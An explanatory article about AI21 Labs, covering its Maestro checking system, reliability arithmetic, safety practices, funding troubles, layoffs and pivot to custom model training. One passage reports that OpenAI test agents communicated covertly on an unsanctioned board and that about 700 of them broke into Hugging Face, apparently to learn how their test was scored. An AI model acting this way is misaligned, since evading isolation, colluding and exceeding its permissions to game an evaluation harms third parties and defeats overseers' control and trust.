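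Explanations can reduce the number. Suppose half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and the machine shows the procedure it uses to multiply. The tester can work out how it would do on every multiplication question and use the whole test for literature, which halves the uncertainty about the overall result. This works only if the machine uses the procedure it shows. Shoham told Calcalist that language models sometimes make up an explanation afterwards, so the explanation has to be something that produced the answer, such as a program or a database lookup. The calculator in MRKL was an explanation of this kind.

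Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that the language models of 2024 understood narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries, but no large or demanding ones. They relied on examples of failure rather than testing a model on 10,000 questions. They also left open whether larger models would be enough or whether neural networks would have to be combined with symbolic methods, a more cautious position than Shoham's 2022 prediction.

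### How Maestro works

AI21 launched Maestro in March 2025 to deal with unreliable models. It works with AI21's own Jamba and with other companies' models, such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Users normally put a task and all its conditions into one prompt and hope it works, a method AI21 calls "prompt and pray". In Maestro, they list the conditions separately as requirements.

Maestro first breaks a complex task into smaller steps. It then simulates different ways of carrying them out and picks the one most likely to give a correct answer, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI21 debuts Maestro AI planning and orchestration system* (2025). AI21 says on its product page that Maestro also runs simulations on a customer's data in advance to adapt to it. One technique is Best-of-N, in which a model writes several answers and Maestro keeps the best. Plushcap (2025), a site that summarises company blogs,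 lists both Best-of-N and a technique called Generate and Fix.

AI21 describes Generate and Fix in its user guide. A model writes an answer, and Maestro scores it from 0 to 1 on each requirement. If any score is below 1, a model revises the answer and Maestro scores it again. The cycle ends when the answer meets every requirement or the budget runs out. Users can choose a low, medium or high budget, and the high budget allows several rounds of fixes and parallel attempts.

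Suppose a shop wants to answer a customer whose vacuum cleaner has lost suction. The reply must be under 100 words, follow the manual, state the warranty period and not promise a refund. Maestro might plan two steps, finding the right pages in the manual and writing the reply. The best of three drafts scores 1 on three requirements but 0 on the fourth because it omits the warranty period. A model adds it, but this brings the reply to 108 words, so it goes through another round. The shop receives the final reply with a score for each requirement and a log of the steps.

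Maestro can only check what the user has asked for. If the shop requires the reply to state the warranty period but doesn't require the period to match the manual, a reply with the wrong number of years can get full marks.

### How much checking helps

Checking matters most in long tasks, because small error rates add up. Goshen made this point at the RAISE Summit, a business conference, where he argued for checking every step. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

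Adding a checker that catches 80% of errors and allows one retry raises each step's chance of success from 95% to 98.8%. The extra 3.8% comes from cases where the first attempt is wrong, the checker catches the error and the retry is right (5% × 80% × 95%). All ten steps then succeed about 89% of the time.

| Checker | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Catches 25% of errors | 68% |
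| Catches 80% of errors | 89% |
| Catches 80%, but half of the retries fail | 74% |
| Catches every error | 98% |

The 89% depends on two generous assumptions. One is that errors are independent, so a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. In practice, a model that has misread a contract once may well misread it the same way again. The fourth row shows the result if it does so half the time.

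The other is that the checker catches 80% of errors. The checker is often a language model, and language models tend to be lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a study from the National University of Singapore in which 14 models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A checker that weak would raise success on the ten-step task only from 60% to about 68%. False alarms matter less, since they mostly cost money for needless retries.

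AI21 found a different weakness in its own checker. According to Plushcap's *April 2026 Summaries* (2026), Maestro's language-model judge rated short, tidy code that looked like a benchmark's official solutions above less polished code that worked. The researchers first suspected that the solutions were in the judge's training data, but the bias persisted on newer problems. They largely corrected it with detailed instructions to put correctness first. Checking can still be useful, but the checker needs as much testing as the model.

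### AI21's results

AI21 said that Maestro raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by "up to 50%" on tasks with many requirements, and brought OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini above 95%. SiliconANGLE noted that these figures came from internal tests, and the press release does not describe the tasks.

Learn Prompting's *AI21 Labs Introduced Maestro* reported more specific results, also from AI21. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Maestro raised GPT-4o's score from about 85% to 91.9%. This removed almost half of the errors, but it is a relative gain of only 8%, so the 50% figure presumably came from a harder test. IFEval suits this method because a simple program can check its instructions, such as a minimum word count. On FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents, Maestro scored 75%, compared with 69% for OpenAI's Assistants service and 59% for a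 common open-source set-up.

These improvements are useful, but they don't meet Shoham's own standard. A system that is right 75% of the time gets one in four questions wrong, and even the best figure, just above 95%, is about the accuracy at which he said a business would be dead.

### From checking answers to tuning agents

In 2026 AI21 began to present Maestro as a tool for tuning agents. A company building an agent has to choose a model, the number of attempts, the amount of checking and other settings, and each choice affects accuracy, cost and speed. Maestro tries out combinations and shows the customer the ones worth considering. Suppose one version of an agent is right 90% of the time at $1 a task, another 85% at 20 cents and a third 84% at 50 cents, all equally fast. The third is not worth considering, because the second is cheaper and more accurate. The first two are on what engineers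 call the Pareto frontier, and the choice between them depends on how much an error would cost.

Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026) covers three further projects, including a router that finds wasted tokens and sends each task to the cheapest model that can handle it. In another project, AI21 changed a coding agent so that it wrote trial solutions first and used them to decide which parts of the program to read. The agent resolved 60.9% of the problems on SWE-rebench, a test of repairing real software.

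In the third project, AI21 took research reports from the agents ranked 7th to 13th on a public benchmark, none of which had scored above 45, and merged them two at a time. The merged reports scored 64.38 and took first place. Reports score well on this benchmark mainly by including the relevant facts, and different agents had found different ones. The method is clever, but running seven agents to produce one report does not fit well with a campaign to save money.

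In the Calcalist interview, Shoham had given one reason for the change when he compared a language model to "a big, hungry beast" that costs more the more one uses it. The new pitch is easier to defend because AI21 now has to promise only the best available compromise, rather than reliability. But AI21 also concedes that many customers will accept some errors if the price is low enough, which Shoham had denied in his argument about the 5%.

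### Shoham's view and the events of 2026

Language models improved greatly between Shoham's first interview and the end of 2026, but they were still inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%. This supports Shoham, and it fits the rule in his paper with Leyton-Brown that anyone who understands a question should be able to answer it when it is reworded. However, the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, and 73% of the errors involved reading images, so a model that handles a bank's letters may do better.

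In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This attack is harder to reconcile with his view. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

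Shoham attributes the danger of AI to nonsense and inaccuracy, but these agents did harm because they were good at breaking into computers. He could reply that such agents are unreliable too, and he did compare AI to a brilliant employee who can destroy the company "with a wave of his hand". Checking the agents' answers would not necessarily have helped, since an agent can meet every requirement for a result and still obtain it by breaking in somewhere. A developer also has to limit what agents can do while they work. Shoham's "too dumb" describes the risk of a wrong answer well, but not the risk of a capable system that pursues the wrong goal.

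### Shashua on alignment and superintelligence

Shashua had written about that second risk before AI21 sold its first language model. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) discussed the alignment problem, the gap between the goal a designer gives a machine and what the designer really wants. They argued that a useful definition must separate "strategic" from "agnostic" misalignment. Roughly, a strategically misaligned system plans its way to a harmful result, while in the agnostic case the harm is a side effect. Without this distinction, they said, every technology would count as unsafe.

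They proved that, under their definition, most learning algorithms then in use did not have the strategic problem, but warned that careless use of the same technology could lead to it. The warning has held up better than the proof, which is little reassurance about the agents of 2026 that planned and coordinated an attack.

By December 2026, five months after the news that he was leaving AI21, Shashua sounded much more impressed by AI than Shoham had that spring. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026), he spoke of an "AlphaGo Zero moment" in mathematics, referring to the 2017 program whose Go moves baffled experts. He singled out Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 problem about the limits of efficient calculation. He said Claude had used mathematical tools that would never have occurred to a human mathematician, and called this "extraordinary out-of-the-box thinking".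 Shashua has a commercial interest in the subject, since he now spends most of his time on doubleAI, a start-up that works on such problems. But the proofs are real, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI's main problem is stupidity.

The two founders' views on checking a model's output are closer than they seem. In mathematics, this checking can be almost perfect. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Globes also mentions, was written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A model can make any number of mistakes on the way to such a proof, because the checker rejects them all. Maestro also checks a model's output, but no program can verify a loan summary or a letter to a customer with that certainty.

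### AI21's own safety practices

In June 2022 AI21, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere published joint principles called *Best practices for deploying language models*. The companies said developers should ban harmful uses and enforce the ban, work to reduce harmful output, document known weaknesses and share what they learn about safety. They also called for diverse teams and fair treatment of the workers who review model output. The principles were voluntary, and the companies set up no outside body to check compliance. AI21 later said it had not filtered harmful content out of Jurassic-2's training data, which fits poorly with the recommendation to reduce sources of bias in such data.

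AI21 was more specific in its 2024 paper on Jamba-1.5. It had written 60 rules on what the models should avoid and grouped them under principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The rules cover areas such as fairness, transparency and security, and the company described them as a business code of conduct that customers could adapt to their own values. Because AI21 published the models' weights, anyone could also retrain the models to ignore the rules.

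The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, has scored AI21 and other AI developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their data, models and policies.

| Edition | AI21's score | Average | AI21's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 25 | 37 | 8th of 10 |
| May 2024 | 75 | 58 | joint 2nd of 14 |
| December 2025 | 66 | 41 | 3rd of 13 |

The jump in 2024 came partly from a change of method. The researchers had searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second they asked companies to report, and AI21 disclosed much that it had previously kept private. They revised the questions for 2025, so the drop to 66 doesn't necessarily mean that AI21 became more secretive. It still scored well above Anthropic, with 46, and OpenAI, with 35. The index scores disclosure rather than safety, so a developer can earn a point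 for stating that it doesn't filter harmful training data.

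## Funding, customers and the end of model sales

AI21 raised about $336 million between 2019 and 2023, which was a lot for an Israeli start-up but very little for a developer of large language models. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had raised $63 billion and Anthropic $46 billion, according to Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit*.

### Investors and the round that never closed

In November 2023 AI21 (2023) announced that it had completed a $208 million Series C round at a valuation of $1.4 billion. The money came in two parts, which Calcalist reported in August and November. Subtracting this round from AI21's total funding leaves $128 million raised earlier, beginning with a seed round in 2019.

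| Date | Amount | Total so far | Investors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to mid-2023 | $128 million | $128 million | Pitango, Walden Catalyst |
| August 2023 | $155 million | $283 million | Google, Nvidia, Shashua |
| November 2023 | $53 million | $336 million | Intel Capital, Comcast Ventures |

Some newspapers give a total almost twice as high. In May 2025 the Israeli press reported that AI21 was raising another $300 million from Google and Nvidia, and many later articles treated the money as received. Adding it to the $336 million gives $636 million, a figure that *After layoffs of more than 60% of employees* (Orbach, 2026) still used in July 2026. Globes reported "almost $700 million" in December 2025, which is presumably the same sum rounded up.

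But the round never closed, as Calcalist's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round* reported on 1 January 2026. Less than two weeks later, Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* gave the total as no more than $336 million and reported that the parties had agreed on the investment but not completed it. AI21 said the investment talks had turned into talks about buying the company, which caused delays. AI21 completed no funding round after November 2023, while its competitors were raising billions.

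### How AI21 tried to earn money

Wordtune depended on subscriptions. If one in twenty of its 3 million users had paid the 2020 price of $9.99 a month for a year, AI21 would have earned about $18 million. That would have been a decent business for a small software company, but from late 2022 anyone could use ChatGPT to rewrite a sentence for free.

AI21 charged developers by the token for both the text its language models read and the text they wrote. At $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written, a customer would pay about 21 cents for a 1,000-token answer to a question about a 100,000-token contract. A company would have to answer some 240 million such questions to earn $50 million. Jamba's small cache lowered the cost of answering each question, but not the number AI21 needed to sell. Customers with their own engineers could also download the first Jamba or Jamba2 and use it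 commercially without paying AI21.

Private deployment suited a small company better. Many businesses don't want to send confidential documents to someone else's servers, so AI21 offered to run its models in a customer's own data centre or in a private section of a public cloud. AI21's *Enterprise AI, Your Way* also promised customers a support engineer and a specialist to design the system. Jamba was available through Nvidia's software for businesses. AI21 said customers used the model for legal documents, internal search and customer service.

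Fnac, a French chain that sells books and electronics, used Jamba to classify data. AI21 said the small model in version 1.6 did this well enough to replace the large model from the previous version. That was a good result for Fnac, but a vendor normally earns less from a customer that switches to a smaller model.

One Zero, an Israeli digital bank, used AI21's Contextual Answers service, which answers questions using only the bank's own information. AI21 named One Zero in its 2023 funding announcement, but Shashua had also founded the bank, so its use of the service is weak evidence of demand from outsiders. Clarivate, an analytics company that used the same service, is better evidence.

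Shoham said at the time that AI21 usually won when it competed with OpenAI for business customers, according to VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs co-founder says we usually win when competing with OpenAI*. AI21's revenue hardly grew in the next two years, so if he was right, the company must have competed for too few customers.

Maestro let AI21 earn money even from customers who preferred another company's model. Globes reported that Maestro grew faster than AI21's other products and that AI21 had put its best people on it.

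### Revenue compared with Cohere and Mistral

AI21 has never published its revenue. In January 2026 Calcalist put it at roughly $50 million a year, about the same as in 2023. In May, Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* cited industry estimates that annual revenue had stayed below $50 million for several years. The same article gave much higher figures for Cohere, which also sells mainly to businesses, and for Mistral.

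| Company | Annual revenue | Last valuation | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 | $50 million or less | $1.4 billion (2023) | 28 or more |
| Cohere | about $200 million | $7 billion | 35 |
| Mistral | about $400 million | $14 billion | 35 |

The annualised figures for Cohere and Mistral project a recent period's revenue over a full year. For a growing company, this gives a higher figure than its revenue over the past year, but the gap is still large.

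The last column helps explain why AI21 could not find a buyer. At 35 times revenue, the company would have been worth at most $1.75 billion, but its shareholders wanted between $2 billion and $3 billion. Buyers also had good reason to offer less, since investors pay such multiples for growth and AI21 had none.

### Wordtune ends and the search for a buyer begins

AI21 stopped developing Wordtune in April 2025 to focus on business customers. Calcalist later called this the first visible sign of deeper trouble. Around the same time, a growing number of senior researchers and executives left for new start-ups. AI21 had reported 260 employees in 2023 and planned to hire another 100 in 2024, but by the end of 2025 it had about 200.

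At the end of December 2025, the Israeli press reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy AI21. Calcalist estimated the price at $2 billion to $3 billion, or $10 million to $15 million per employee. In the newspaper's view, Nvidia mainly wanted the researchers, because AI21 had no breakout product. Nvidia already had a large business in Israel, where it had bought the chip-networking company Mellanox for $7 billion and, since 2023, two AI companies for a combined $1 billion.

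The company's statements over the next two weeks were hard to reconcile. Goshen told employees in an email that both AI21 and Nvidia had denied the report, but that AI21 was in talks with several parties, including Nvidia. On 7 January Shashua told Bloomberg that there were talks with Nvidia and others, but "nothing even close to talking about it in the press", as quoted in Calcalist's *There are talks with Nvidia and others*. Within days AI21 said that it "has not held discussions with Nvidia about an acquisition".

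Globes pointed out that all of these statements can be true if "acquisition" is taken narrowly. Large technology companies had begun to hire a start-up's staff and license its technology without buying the company. Google had done this with Character.AI, and Nvidia with the chip designer Groq. The buyer gets the people it wants and avoids a long regulatory review. Globes had already reported that some of AI21's potential buyers wanted such a deal, while AI21 hoped to sell the whole company. The talks with Nvidia, which led to no sale, could also have concerned another investment.

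### The Nebius deal and the layoffs

The next potential buyer was Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. AI21 confirmed that the two companies had discussed an investment or a sale. On 18 May 2026, with no sale agreed, AI21 announced that it was laying off 110 of its 180 employees. Most of those who stayed were developers.

AI21 also stopped selling language models and developing Jamba. It said in a statement quoted in Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* that the models were "not a sufficient source of income on their own". From then on, it would put all its resources into tuning agents with Maestro. It announced agreements worth tens of millions of dollars with Maestro customers, including Nebius, and a partnership with Wix, an Israeli maker of website-building software.

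AI21 describes its agreement with Nebius as a commercial partnership in which Nebius builds Maestro into its cloud service, and it denies having sold the company. But Calcalist's sources said that Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for the team. They expected much of the engineering staff to join Nebius and move into its Tel Aviv offices. Calcalist called this an "acquihire", a deal made mainly to obtain a company's employees.

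The accounts partly overlap. Both involve tens of millions of dollars, although AI21 attributed that sum to several customers. A contract to build Maestro into a cloud service would also keep many engineers busy with Nebius's work even if they stayed at AI21. Six months later AI21 still had its own management, new customers and job openings, so Nebius evidently did not absorb the whole company, though some of the engineers may have moved.

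### Shashua's departure

In July 2026 Shashua told AI21 that he intended to leave the company and its board. He had been its chairman but had long since withdrawn from its daily business. In late 2023, around the time AI21 completed its last funding round, he co-founded AAI, now called doubleAI, with Mobileye chief technology officer Shai Shalev-Shwartz and a group of former doctoral students. DoubleAI later raised hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of more than $1 billion, Calcalist reported.

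Weisberg (2026), in *The serial entrepreneur parts with his baby*, reported at the end of July that Shashua was also giving up the leadership of Mobileye to spend his time on research at doubleAI. By then OrCam, another company he had founded, had lost most of its value, and One Zero was losing money. His departure from AI21 was therefore partly a change in his own plans, though he would probably have found the company harder to leave if it had been thriving.

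### Why the business failed

Calcalist's main explanation is that AI21 did too many things at once. It ran a writing app for consumers while training large models and selling them to businesses, and it later added Maestro. In *We went through five stages of grief in an hour*, a Globes interview with Shoham and Goshen, Gilad (2026) counts four changes of business focus. Each change must have taken time and driven away some existing customers. But Mistral offers a consumer chatbot alongside its models for businesses, and it grew quickly, so a broad range of products does not in itself make a company fail.

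Globes put more weight on capital. A leading developer needs billions of dollars a year for processors and data centres, and AI21 had $336 million for its whole history. Globes believed that AI21 had bought few processors and rented most of its computing from cloud companies. Lack of capital explains well why AI21 could not keep up with OpenAI, but is less convincing as a reason for its gap with Cohere, which has raised a little over $2 billion. In late 2023 AI21 had $208 million in new funding and, by Calcalist's estimate, revenue of about $50 million. Investors would probably have supplied more if that revenue had doubled each year, so the shortage of money was as much a result of weak sales as a cause of them.

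AI21 blamed the war in Israel for some of its difficulties, but the war can't have been the main reason investors stopped funding the company, because they were still willing to fund Israeli AI companies. AI21 completed its Series C in November 2023, weeks after the war in Gaza began. Shashua's other AI company raised far more during the following years, and one of its investors was Pitango, which had also backed AI21. The war certainly disrupted AI21's work. When Calcalist interviewed Shoham in 2026, the offices were almost empty because Iran was firing missiles at Tel Aviv, and an earlier missile had hit the building next door.

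The last explanation is that the market wasn't ready. AI21 offered specialised, dependable systems when most buyers wanted a general model. Critics told Calcalist that Shashua typically tries to educate a market instead of adapting to it. The founders may well have been early, but Cohere reached four times AI21's revenue by selling to the same kind of cautious business customer, so there was demand. AI21 also had trouble showing that its models were more dependable than others. Jamba did well in the company's own tests but poorly in independent ones, and a bank comparing suppliers could see both sets of results.

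Weak models seem to be the best single explanation, and too little capital and frequent changes of direction made them harder to improve. Maestro, the only product that did not depend on AI21's own models, was relatively successful, which fits this view.

### AI21 at the end of 2026

Goshen and Shoham had been AI21's co-chief executives. Goshen is now the only chief executive, and Shoham has taken over from Shashua as chairman. AI21 says its mission is to let every company "own its specialized, frontier-level intelligence".

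AI21 sells custom model training as "lab-as-a-service". Its researchers take an existing language model and train it further for one customer's work. Engineers call this post-training, which Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes as teaching a general model a specific job. The customer keeps the resulting model and can run it on its own computers.

AI21's *LAB-AS-A-SERVICE MODEL TRAINING* sets out the steps. For a payroll company, the researchers would first collect real questions about tax and wages and agree with the customer on what counts as a good answer. These questions and standards become the test for all later work. The team then trains the model on examples of good answers and on the model's own attempts, which the team scores. At the same time, the team adjusts the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. This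 part builds on Maestro's search for the best combination of accuracy and cost. Finally, the team makes the system fast enough for daily use and leaves the test and the training method with the customer, who can repeat the training as new questions come in.

AI21 reports that a model for Emet, part of the payroll company Deel, improved by 20.7 points and ended up 8 points above the best general models. It says another customer's model gained 41 points and finished about 10 points ahead. These figures imply that the two models started roughly 13 and 31 points behind, so much of the gain was catching up. The models were also tested on the same kind of work they were trained on, and AI21 doesn't name the general models it used for comparison. A lead of 8 points is valuable to a payroll company, but the next general model could erase it. AI21 responds that customers can keep retraining their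 models on new data.

The idea has precedents at AI21, which already offered custom versions of Jurassic-1 in 2021. In 2023, Goshen was telling investors that one size doesn't fit all. Unlike before, customers now own the model they pay for. AI21 no longer needs to build a competitive general model, since it can start from someone else's. But it is now selling its researchers' time. To reach $50 million a year in revenue, a staff of 70 would have to bring in more than $700,000 each.

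In the Globes interview of 5 November 2026, the founders discussed their mistakes, what they called a healthy parting from Shashua, and a new product that Nvidia had embraced. The product was very probably the training service, which AI21 was advertising later that month. Nvidia has an interest in such services because companies that train and run their own models need processors, and it publishes the open-weight Nemotron models for them to start from. But it also supports AI21's competitors. In December, Scale AI, a much larger company, presented its own post-training service at Nvidia's conference in Washington. That service adapts Nemotron for businesses and government agencies.
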